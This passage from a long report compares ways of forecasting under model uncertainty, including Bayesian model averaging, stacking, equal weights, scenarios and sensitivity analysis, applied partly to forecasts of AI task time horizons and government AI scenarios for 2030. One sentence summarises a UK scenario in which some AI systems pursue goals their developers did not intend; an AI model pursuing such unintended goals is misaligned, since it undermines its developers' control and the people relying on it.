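5. Check the shape parameter of the Pareto distribution. If it is above 0.7, the shortcut is unreliable for that observation, and the model needs an exact refit without it.

These probabilities depend much less on the priors than a marginal likelihood does, because each prediction uses all the other observations. If the data determine a quadratic's curvature reasonably well, making the prior on that curvature ten times wider would barely change the quadratic's leave-one-out predictions.

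However, the estimates are noisy in small samples. Yao and colleagues found them poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A quadratic curve with random scatter has four parameters, so it needs data from about 20 AI systems, and forecasters who fit curves to METR's time horizons have only a couple dozen.

Pseudo-BMA uses the same probabilities in a simpler way. It adds up each model's leave-one-out log scores,

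elpdₖ = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

and makes the weight of model k proportional to exp(elpdₖ). In other words, it puts this sum where BMA has the log marginal likelihood. In the example with 101 As and 99 Bs, the two methods give the same odds of 64 to 1. Pseudo-BMA treats the sum as exact, although another 200 observations would have given a different one.

A stabilised version, pseudo-BMA+, allows for this with a Bayesian bootstrap. The forecaster draws random weights for the observations, recalculates the sums and the model weights, and averages the model weights over many draws. In the example, the reweighted data favour model A in about 56% of draws, and in nearly every draw the favoured model gets almost all the weight. Model A's average weight is therefore about 0.56, close to its stacking weight. If the split were 120 to 80, pseudo-BMA+ would give model A about 0.998, while stacking would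 give it 0.63. The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about which model is best, so when little of that uncertainty remains, pseudo-BMA+ puts nearly all the weight on one model.

### Simulations with a known answer

Yao and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none was correct. As the sample grew from 3 to 200 observations, BMA moved towards the single model centred on 3, while stacking kept a combination. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the better average log score except in extremely small samples. The formula for normal distributions gives the size of the possible gain. With unlimited data, the model centred on 3 scores 0.08 per observation below the true distribution, while a 60:40 mixture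 of the models centred on 3 and 4 scores only about 0.01 below it.

They then held the sample at 15 observations and added extra copies of the model centred on 4. Each copy had its own prior probability, so BMA put more and more weight on that distribution, and BMA's forecasts got worse. Stacking was unaffected, apart from numerical noise, because a copy makes no new mixtures possible.

The second test used a design adapted from Breiman. The outcome depended on 15 predictors, which together accounted for four fifths of its variance. Each of the 15 regressions used only one predictor. The researchers ran 100 repetitions at sample sizes from 5 to 200 and scored each forecast on 200 new observations. Stacking did best overall, even in small samples. BMA did better than selecting any single model, but lost that advantage as the sample grew.

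When the researchers instead gave the first regression one predictor, the second two and so on, the largest regression was the true one. In this M-closed case, BMA should do well. In large samples almost every method put all its weight on the true regression, but BMA and selection by marginal likelihood did much worse. Yao and colleagues blame the priors, which were normal distributions with a scale of 10 for every coefficient. The test is partly unfair to BMA because these priors were careless, but many analysts use similarly loose priors by default. Stacking, meanwhile, had unstable weights in very small samples.

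Stacking and pseudo-BMA+ were also compared with a single large model that estimates the weights and the parameters together. With three candidate models and 4 to 50 observations, both methods scored better than the joint model in every setting, and the joint model took about 30 times as long to run.

A model's stacking weight is quite different from the probability that the model is true. Yao and colleagues fitted eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells had switched to a safer well. Most of the weight went to a flexible curve, but a simple regression got 0.09, which would be hard to interpret as a probability because the flexible model contains the simple one as a special case. The simple regression helps because the flexible curve bends implausibly at very short distances, and mixing the two makes the bend shallower.

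Even a good weighting can give a poor forecast if the models are poor. When Nold and colleagues stacked models of children's reading scores, they therefore also simulated data from the fitted models and compared the simulated data with the real data within particular groups. Such checks can show that every candidate model fails for the same group.

### Letting an AI system write the models

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, applied stacking to statistical models written by an AI system. They started from a method called Large Language Bayes, in which the AI system reads a description of a problem and writes many models as short programs. The original method fits each program to the data and combines the results by BMA, although the true model may not be among them.

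The researchers had the AI system Qwen2.5 Coder 32B write 250 programs for each of three tasks, and kept the distinct ones that ran. The programs predicted the expected annual losses of American counties from hurricanes, from inland flooding or from wildfire. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The researchers replaced each leave-one-out log probability with a lower bound that is easier to compute, and added a penalty for moving too far from the BMA weights.

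| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weights, as intended, but made the forecasts hardly better or worse. In the hurricane task, BMA gave all its weight to a program that got almost none from stacking, yet the scores differed by only 0.016. Very different weights can therefore produce about equally good forecasts. Bhide and colleagues consider the dispersed weights a more faithful picture of uncertainty about the models, but the evidence for that is thin, because ten test counties per task are too few to show which set of weights is closer to the right one.

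### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have long found that a plain average often does as well as an average with carefully estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle because the estimated weights use information that the plain average leaves out.

In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) used three models to forecast seven American economic series, including inflation, wages and interest rates, one quarter ahead for 184 quarters. The first was a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from recent values of all of them. The second was a dynamic factor model, which traces many series to a few hidden common causes. The third was a general equilibrium model, built on a theory of how households and firms behave. Statistical tests rejected all three as descriptions of the data.

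The table gives total log scores. In every row but the last, the weights start equal at the beginning of each column's period and use only data from that period. The last row uses the best fixed weights in hindsight.

| Forecast | 1966–2011 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | −1,083.86 | −540.66 | −410.87 |
| BMA | −1,084.96 | −541.75 | −411.97 |
| Weights refitted every quarter for the best past log score | −1,043.41 | −529.97 | −407.58 |
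| Equal weights | −1,036.72 | −526.06 | −411.36 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | −1,036.58 | −523.66 | −402.62 |

Over the whole period, equal weighting beat BMA by 48 points, which means it gave the actual outcomes about 30% more probability per quarter, as a geometric average. It also beat the refitted weights by nearly 7 points. Amisano and Geweke explain that the log score changes little near the best weights, so finding them exactly would have gained little, while refitting added noise every quarter. The best weights in hindsight were almost equal, at 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38.

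For the two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 2, equal weights give a combined variance of 0.75, 12.5% above the minimum of 0.67. If the errors are normal, independent over time and drawn from an unchanging distribution, estimating the weight from n past pairs of errors raises the variance above the minimum by an average fraction of 1/(n − 2). The estimated weight therefore gives a lower variance on average only when n exceeds 10. If the error variances are 1 and 1.2, equal weights raise the variance less than 1% above the minimum, and n must exceed 122 for the estimated weight to do better. Estimated weights need a longer record when the forecasts are closer in quality, and each additional model adds another weight to estimate.

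Equal weights do worse when the models differ a lot in quality. From 1985 to 2007 the American economy was unusually stable, and the best weights in hindsight gave 0.89 to the vector autoregression and nothing to the general equilibrium model. Refitted weights beat equal weights by almost 4 points in those years. But the calculation started afresh in 1985, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to discard the earlier record. *Prediction with Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2011) reported an earlier run on slightly shorter data. Its scores for the separate periods add up to the total, which is consistent with the weights having carried over from 1966. In that run the refitted weights gave the outcomes of 1985 to 2007 about 3% less probability per quarter than equal weights did.

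Like equal prior probabilities, equal weights depend on how the forecaster draws up the list of models. Equal weighting also keeps models that the data have already discredited. In an equal average of four models, the simple S-curve for METR's time horizon would keep a quarter of the weight even after AI systems had passed its implied ceiling of about four and a half hours. On any one outcome, the log score of an equal average of K models is at most ln K below that of the best model. For four models this limit is 1.39, which is still a large loss if it recurs.

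Armstrong (2020), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and using different weights where the forecaster has good information about which method is most accurate. With five or more forecasts, he prefers a trimmed mean, which drops the extremes before averaging. Yao and colleagues suggest putting a prior on the weights to stabilize them when there are many models. Centring that prior on equal weights would be a compromise between equal and estimated weights, because the weights would move away from equal only when the evidence is strong.

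### When the future differs from the held-out past

The main objection to stacking is that held-out data still come from the past. Le and Clarke proved that, with enough data, the weights that do best in leave-one-out tests also minimise the forecaster's expected loss on a new observation. But they assumed that the observations were independent and that a true model exists, even if nobody can write it down. The proof does not apply to M-open problems as they strictly define them, because there is then no true distribution over which to take the expectation.

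The problem is worse for time series, because leaving out one observation tests how well a model fills gaps, while a forecast depends on how well it extrapolates. For example, a forecaster who leaves out an AI system released in 2024 predicts its time horizon from systems released both before and after it. An exponential and a quadratic curve may both do this well, since they have similar values in the middle of the record.

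Leave-future-out validation tries to correct this by testing each model only on observations later than those used to fit it. The forecaster fits every model to the first m observations, records the probability that it gives to the observation h steps later, adds one observation to the fit and repeats. The weights then maximise

Σₜ ln [ Σₖ wₖ p(yₜ₊ₕ | y₁, …, yₜ, Mₖ) ], for t from m to n − h

The refitted weights of Amisano and Geweke follow this pattern, with h equal to one quarter. They had 184 quarters to work with.

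A short series leaves few tests. With 20 AI systems and a first fit to ten of them, there are ten forecasts of the next system but only five that look six systems ahead. Those five forecasts also overlap, so a single surprise can cause errors in several of them. Ten observations are also too few to estimate a quadratic curve reliably, so the test may penalize the quadratic for early errors that it would no longer make when fitted to the full record.

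Shorter forecasts can be tested more often, but the results are less informative about long-run accuracy. Suppose an exponential and a quadratic curve agree today in both level and slope, and the quadratic has a curvature of 0.2 when time is in years. After three months their predicted time horizons differ by about 1%, which is too small to detect given the scatter between AI systems. After three years they differ by a factor of six. A forecaster who uses three-month scores to weight three-year forecasts must assume that the same models predict well over both periods.

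Even a long record can test models only under conditions that have already occurred. If time horizons have not yet begun to level off, no held-out observation can raise a saturating curve's weight for predicting that they will. Its weight then depends on how well it tracked the earlier growth, and the forecaster has to judge from other evidence whether a ceiling is near.

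## Scenarios and sensitivity analysis without probabilities

Some planners would refuse to assign a probability to a question such as whether AI capability is near a ceiling. They argue that a probability with no basis misleads more than a stated range, because readers cannot tell such a probability from one based on a long record and so plan around it with the same confidence.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time of some AI capability will be between 4 and 12 months. If she treats every doubling time in the range as equally likely, the chance that it will be below six months is 2/8, or 25%. She could also describe the range as one to three doublings a year and treat every growth rate as equally likely. A doubling time below six months means more than two doublings a year, which now has a chance of 50%. Both descriptions state the same range, and she has no reason to prefer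 either. But if a precaution is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds a third, her choice of unit determines whether she should take it.

Whoever decides on the precaution will act as if the chance were above or below a third, whatever the forecaster publishes, as a defender of probabilities can point out. But a decision-maker who sees only the range knows that she is supplying that judgement herself. If she reads "50%", she cannot tell that another unit would have halved it. The range also has a weakness, since somebody has to justify the 4 and the 12.

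### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s while studying nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He had no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate frequencies. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. In two articles of 1985, he recalled that his team's first scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, such as high and low prices, and were little help to managers. The later ones separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. They also showed managers that oil would stay cheap only if three very unlikely events happened together. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Wack assigned no numerical probabilities, but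 he was telling managers which future not to expect. The early practice was therefore less neutral about likelihood than some of its successors.

### Deep uncertainty

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) made a general argument for refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios. They define deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that relates the main driving forces, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes.

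Standard decision analysis weights each outcome by its likelihood and picks the option with the best average. Lempert and his co-authors concede that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold, but they deny that the assumptions hold for the long term. A radical invention or a political revolution could dominate the outcome, and nobody can know how likely either is. Asking experts does not solve the problem, because they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. If the likelihoods are wrong, the option with the best calculated average may not be the best choice.

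Another argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is political. In a dispute over climate policy, for example, each party can choose likelihoods for high emissions, cheap clean technology or abrupt climate change that support the policy it already wants. The evidence is often too weak to rule these choices out, so the disagreement over policy becomes a disagreement over probabilities. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* makes a related objection to methods that need a model of the system, a scale of values and prior probabilities before they can begin. The objection partly applies to BMA, which needs models and prior probabilities but not a scale of values.

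The argument is weaker for shorter-range forecasts. Lempert and his co-authors accept that modellers can defend their choices by repeatedly comparing predictions with data, which is impossible for a forecast of the next century. A forecast of next year's time horizon falls between these two cases, because METR's measurements will soon test it, but a single result will provide little evidence about whether the stated probability was right.

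### Possibilism

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav defend possibilism, the view that forecasters who lack a basis for probabilities should report which outcomes are possible. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections and some alternatives*, argue that the theory and evidence in climate science basically rule out probability distributions for future climate. They acknowledge the view that experts may supply such distributions if they recognise the risks, but they prefer possibilism.

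A formal version of possibilism gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one outcome at 1. A group of outcomes has the highest degree of any of its members. Because the degrees do not have to add up to one, exponential, superexponential and saturating growth can all be fully possible. Splitting superexponential growth into a quadratic and a power-law curve does not change its degree of possibility, whereas under equal prior probabilities the same split raised its probability from a third to a half.

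Even without probabilities, forecasters have to decide which outcomes count as possible. Betz (2010), in *What's the Worst Case?*, points out that if they report only outcomes they have shown to be consistent with their knowledge, they will omit dangers that nobody has managed to check, but if they report everything they cannot refute, the range may become too wide to use. Betz therefore wants them to distinguish between outcomes they have shown to be possible and outcomes that somebody has merely described and nobody has refuted.

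In a 2015 paper, he also pointed out that climate models contain assumptions their builders know to be false, so it is unclear why their results should count as possible at all. The same problem applies to AI growth curves. If a saturating curve levels off in 2027, the forecaster still needs some further reason to think a plateau that year is possible, such as a plausible account of how chips or training data could run short by then.

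### Changing one assumption at a time

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on each assumption. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses a baseline, a low and a high value for each input, then changes one input at a time while holding the others at their baselines. With k inputs, this takes 2k + 1 runs. The inputs that change the result the most deserve the most attention. METR tests its time horizons partly in this way.

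*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes, for example, a scenario in which AI systems match humans at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. The scenario assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure Hobbs and his colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". AI systems would reach this level in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if there were no acceleration.

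A sensitivity test that changes one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only when two assumptions change together. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many years AI systems will take to reach some threshold. In her baseline, chips are scarce and AI systems cannot speed up research.

| | Chip supply stays tight | Chip supply expands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems cannot speed up research | 10 years | 10 years |
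| AI systems can speed up research | 10 years | 4 years |

Changing both assumptions together lowers the answer from 10 years to 4, but changing either alone leaves it at 10, so an analyst who varies them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni point out that all the runs lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of possible inputs. This ball is a circle covering 79% of the square when there are two inputs, but it fills only 0.25% of the cube when there are ten.

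### Changing assumptions together

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once and divides the variation in the result among them. The mathematician Ilya Sobol gave the usual measure. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order Sobol index is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

To find the numerator, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at each of its values, averages Y over the other inputs, and takes the variance of these averages. The index is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xᵢ.

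In the example, suppose each assumption has an even chance of changing. The four results of 10, 10, 10 and 4 years have a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 6.75. The average is 10 years if AI systems cannot speed up research and 7 if they can. These two averages have a variance of 2.25, so the index for this assumption is 2.25/6.75, or one third. Chip supply has the same index. The interaction between the two assumptions accounts for the remaining third of the variance. The total-effect index, which adds an input's interactions to its own contribution, is two thirds for each.

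For a large simulation, the analyst estimates these shares by sampling:

1. Draw two independent sets, A and B, of N input combinations each.
2. For each input, make another set that takes that input from B and all the others from A.
3. Run the simulation on every set. Comparing the results gives both indices for each input.

This takes N(k + 2) model runs for k inputs and N draws, so ten inputs and 1,000 draws require 12,000 runs. That many runs is trivial for a growth curve but may be infeasible for a large climate model.

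The calculation needs a probability distribution for the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal to give probabilities. If each assumption in the example had a 10% chance of changing, each first-order index would fall from 0.33 to 0.09, and the interaction would account for 82% of the variance. Analysts who distrust probabilities can use the distribution only to spread runs over the range, without treating it as a claim about likelihood. They should then check whether the ranking of the inputs changes under a different distribution.

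Neither method can test an assumption built into the model's structure. Lempert and his co-authors discuss World3, the simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Its runs tended to end in the collapse of the world economy. The model had 149 equations and tables, but critics complained that it left out prices. In a market, a scarce resource becomes more expensive, so people use less of it or find substitutes. No change to World3's parameters would have added this mechanism.

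### Extreme bounds and economic growth

The economist Edward Leamer wanted researchers to test their structures as well. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), he complained that they tried many regressions and published the ones they liked. His remedy, extreme bounds analysis, reports the whole range of answers. In the form that later became common, the researcher has one variable of interest, a few that every regression includes, and a pool of doubtful ones. She works as follows:

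1. Run a regression with every permitted combination of the doubtful variables.
2. In each, record the estimated coefficient β̂ on the variable of interest and its standard error.
3. Take the lowest value of β̂ − 2 standard errors and the highest value of β̂ + 2 standard errors across all the regressions.
4. Call the result robust if both bounds have the same sign, and fragile otherwise.

Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, used this method to study why some economies grow faster than others. Earlier studies had found more than 50 variables significant in at least one regression. Levine and Renelt used data on 119 countries from 1960 to 1989. Every regression included investment, initial income, schooling and population growth, plus up to three doubtful variables. The link between growth and investment was robust, but almost all the measures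 of trade, government spending, monetary policy and political stability were fragile.

Sala-i-Martin (1997) replied in *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* that the extreme bounds test was too strict for almost any variable to pass. A variable fails if just one of its intervals includes zero, even if that regression fits the data very poorly. He always included three variables and tested 59 others, each in combination with every possible set of three from the remaining 58. This required 30,856 regressions per variable, or about 1.8 million in total.

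He instead weighted each regression by its likelihood and calculated how much of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero. For 22 of the 59 variables, at least 95% of it did. These included investment in equipment, the number of years an economy had been open to trade, and the frequency of revolutions and coups, but no measure of government spending.

Many results held up once the regressions were weighted, but this again raised the question of how to choose the weights. Weights based on fit can mislead, because a regression may fit well by including something that growth itself causes, as when a booming country invests more. Sala-i-Martin recognised this and also reported results with equal weights, which were similar. However, Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth: Will Data Tell?*, later found that BMA picked out different variables after fairly small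 revisions to the international income data.

Extreme bounds analysis also involves weights, because its verdict depends entirely on the least favourable regression. Adding a doubtful variable to the pool can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so a critic who keeps adding variables can make almost any result look fragile. A robust result is therefore quite informative, but a fragile one may reflect only a single bad regression, so the reader needs to see which regression produced the bound.

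### From many model runs to the conditions for failure

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the purpose of the computation is better decisions, not better predictions. The method runs roughly as follows:

1. The analysts and the people affected list the available actions, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships between all of these.
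2. They choose one or more candidate plans.
3. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds to millions of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
4. The analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. They revise the plan or compare it with alternatives, and repeat the process.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes the goal as a plan that does well enough in as many futures as possible. Such a plan need not be the best in any of them.

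Suppose an agency plans to revise its rules on AI every three years, and considers the plan a failure if the best AI system's time horizon grows more than a hundredfold between revisions. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, so if the doubling time is constant, the plan fails when it is below 36/6.6, or about 5.4 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the plan fails when the first doubling takes less than about 7.2 months. The exponential fit to METR's data gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, which is below both thresholds. If that estimate holds, the plan fails under either growth curve, so the agency doesn't need to assign probabilities to the two curves to judge the plan.

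With dozens of assumptions, nobody can derive such conditions by hand, so an algorithm searches the runs for simple rules that separate failures from successes. Analysts judge each rule by its coverage, the share of all failures that meet the rule, and its density, the share of runs meeting the rule that are failures. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and 180 runs meet a rule, of which 150 fail, the rule's coverage is 75% and its density is 83%. A rule with more conditions usually has higher density but lower coverage.

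Lempert and his co-authors tried the approach on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They varied, among other things, the rate of economic growth and how quickly growth became less polluting, and scored each strategy by several measures that reflected different values. No fixed strategy did well across the range. A strategy that set a strict environmental goal but relaxed it if the cost became too high did better.

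They also worked out how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify switching to another strategy. The calculation uses regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best alternative in the same future. Suppose the three-year plan has a regret of 10 in the futures where it fails and 0 elsewhere, while annual revision has a regret of 0 in those futures and 2 elsewhere, because of its extra cost. If p is the probability of the bad futures, annual revision is better on average when 10p exceeds 2(1 − p), or when p is above one sixth. People whose estimates of p are 30% and 60% can therefore agree on annual revision. If their estimates are 10% and 30%, they would choose different plans, and the method only shows where they disagree.

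### Two sets of AI scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and his colleagues describe four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine experts and rated the capabilities in each scenario on nine scales, from language to robotics. They also give arguments for and against each scenario and a historical precedent for it. The precedent for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

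An annex turns the trajectories into time horizons for mid-2030 at a 50% success rate. These are some of the values:

| Trajectory | Assumption | Software | Using a computer by sight | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | one more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Continues | doubling time stays the same | 24 days | over 1 month | 1 day |
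| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time | over 1 month | over 1 month | 1 day |

The annex counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so its days have 24 hours. The 24 days for software are therefore about 72 eight-hour working days, or more than three months of work. In their summary of that scenario, Hobbs and his colleagues describe tasks that take a person roughly a month, so readers could easily underestimate how long the tasks are.

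The software values start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, cites METR's estimate that the horizon had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published its paper. By that estimate, all four trajectories started too low. Twelve hours is already about three times the value for 2030 if progress stalls, and even the accelerating trajectory allowed for less than one doubling in the six months after GPT-5, to under 4.6 hours. The estimate is very uncertain, however, and METR's larger task suite may explain part of the gap. Hobbs and his colleagues also call the extrapolations illustrative and rely mainly on other evidence for their scenarios.

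The British set has five scenarios. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only Open Frontier brings widespread harms. Progress continues in Augmented Growth, where workers adapt, and in Transformation Economy, where AI displaces many of them. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so that departments can use them to test policies.

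The office first applied its method in 2023, to five uncertainties, including capability and safety. Each had two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its analysts discarded those they considered incoherent or implausible, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office added the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and put each uncertainty on a five-point scale, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

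Neither body assigns probabilities. Hobbs and his colleagues write that it is "difficult to accurately forecast or assign likelihoods to these scenarios", and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That is too strong as a general claim, since METR's results in early 2026 made a stall at four hours much harder to believe, even though more data could not settle what AI systems will do in 2030.

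There is also a technical obstacle to assigning probabilities, though neither source gives it as its reason. Probabilities add up to one only over mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case. The British scenarios can blend or follow one another, and Hobbs and his colleagues say theirs are not exhaustive. Anyone who wanted probabilities would first have to replace the stories with categories, such as ranges of the time horizon on a fixed date.

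Both documents still contain judgements of likelihood. Most of the OECD's experts expected something like slowing or continuing progress, although all of them considered a wide range plausible. The Government Office for Science states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that systems will likely become more autonomous by 2030. These statements partly rank the scenarios by likelihood, but a ranking in words is harder to check later than one in numbers.

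### Whether choosing the list is already a weighting

Critics object that people who publish scenarios without probabilities still assign weights implicitly. Futures left out get no attention, and those included get roughly equal attention, which some readers may take to mean that they are equally likely. The choice of scenarios also depends on the opinions of the people choosing them.

Choosing scenarios can involve a lot of judgement. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems at least triple the speed of AI research. The answers can be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types. They left out futures in which powerful AI systems are freely available and nobody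 misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to prepare for danger, but a reader who treated the scenarios as a forecast would overestimate the risk from freely available systems.

Defenders reply that a list of scenarios for testing plans does not have to be representative. An engineer who tests a bridge against an extreme flood is not predicting the flood. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, make the selection less subjective by deriving it from the decision. In a study of California water management, they ran many simulations and used statistical analysis to find the cases that mattered most to the choice between policies. Because plans have different weak points, each needs its own scenarios.

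The reply works well for scenarios that analysts derive in this way. It is weaker for a general set that a government publishes for every department to use, because no single plan determines which futures belong in it. Even Groves and Lempert's method can find only failures that occur within the simulation and its input ranges. The OECD's trajectories illustrate the risk. All four shared a starting point and an initial doubling time, so the spread between them did not reflect the possibility that either might be wrong. Publishing those shared assumptions and the discarded combinations would at least let other people redo the calculations with different assumptions.

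## What a model's probability means when no model is true

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) assumes that one of the candidate models is true, but hardly anyone believes this of curves for AI capability. A forecaster who gives the exponential curve a weight of 0.71 would, if asked, put the chance that it is true at zero. The weights must therefore measure something other than the probability that each model is true.

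Le and Clarke think the status of the prior is unclear when none of the models is true. They suggest treating a prior weight as a "pseudo-belief", the weight a forecaster would give a model in advance if she regarded using it as an action rather than a claim about the world. In a blog post, *"When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), one of Yao's co-authors, wrote that he is "almost never interested" in the probability of a model given the data. He still sees a use for averaging, because people often have only flawed models and need forecasts in the meantime.

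### Weight gathers on the nearest wrong model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model f is from the true distribution g:

D(g, f) = ∫ g(y) ln [ g(y) / f(y) ] dy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model from the true distribution is the amount by which the model's average log score falls below the true distribution's. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 per toss.

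With equal priors, the log odds between two models are the running total of the differences in their log scores. For independent observations and a fixed list of models, the average difference settles down to the difference between their divergences:

(1/n) ln [ p(M₁ | y) / p(M₂ | y) ] → D₂ − D₁

If M₁ has the smaller divergence, its odds grow exponentially with the number of observations. Robert Berk showed more generally in 1966 that when a model is wrong, the posterior distribution concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest divergence.

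The odds between two models can grow quickly. Suppose one model's average log score is better by 0.05, which means it gives each outcome about 5% more probability on average. After 20 observations its expected lead in total log score is 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. After 200 observations the lead is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. These odds depend only on the gap between the models, so they are the same whether the models' divergences from the truth are 0.01 and 0.06, which makes both nearly right, or 3.01 and 3.06, which makes both very poor.

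Chance also affects the total. If the difference in scores varies from one observation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5, the better model's lead after 200 observations has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 7, so the worse model is ahead in about 8% of data sets. The expected lead grows in proportion to n and the chance variation only in proportion to √n, so the better model eventually leads, but this can take a very large number of observations if the average difference in scores is small.

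### Equally wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when competing models are equally wrong. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. The models start with equal probabilities. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the posterior depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of 12 is enough to raise one model's probability above 0.99.

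| Tosses | Standard deviation of the gap | Data sets in which neither model exceeds 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 32 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

More tosses make the problem worse. The proportion of heads approaches one half, but the gap between the numbers of heads and tails keeps growing, and the posterior is still moderate only within a range of 11 outcomes. With a million tosses, BMA is almost certain to forecast heads with a probability very close to 0.4 or 0.6, and chance determines which. Equal weights would give the correct probability, 0.5.

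Exact ties are rare in practice, so Yang and Zhu also compared a model with a probability of 0.42 against one with 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and is eventually favored. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. The log odds favor the better model by about 7.4 on average, but their standard deviation is 11.5. The worse model's posterior probability exceeds 0.99 in more than 1% of data sets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. This happens because the two models err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.40 with 0.42, which err in the same direction, the better model dominated.

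They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology routinely give family trees of species a probability close to 100%, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. They simulated DNA sequences for four species from a known tree in which two of the branchings were very close together. The simulated DNA changed faster at some sites than at others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all sites. Every candidate model was therefore wrong, and the one with the true tree was only slightly less wrong than the others. A wrong tree got more than 99% of the probability in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of those with 10,000.

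When two models make the same predictions once fitted, their posterior probabilities can vary widely between data sets, however long the record. Suppose a pair of scales has no bias, but one model assumes a negative bias of unknown size and the other a positive one. Both fit best with a bias near zero, and the posterior probability of either model varies roughly like a number drawn at random from 0 to 1. Yang and Zhu think this may do little harm, since both models lead to the same scientific conclusion. That is less reassuring for forecasters, because two growth curves can nearly coincide over the record and separate soon afterwards.

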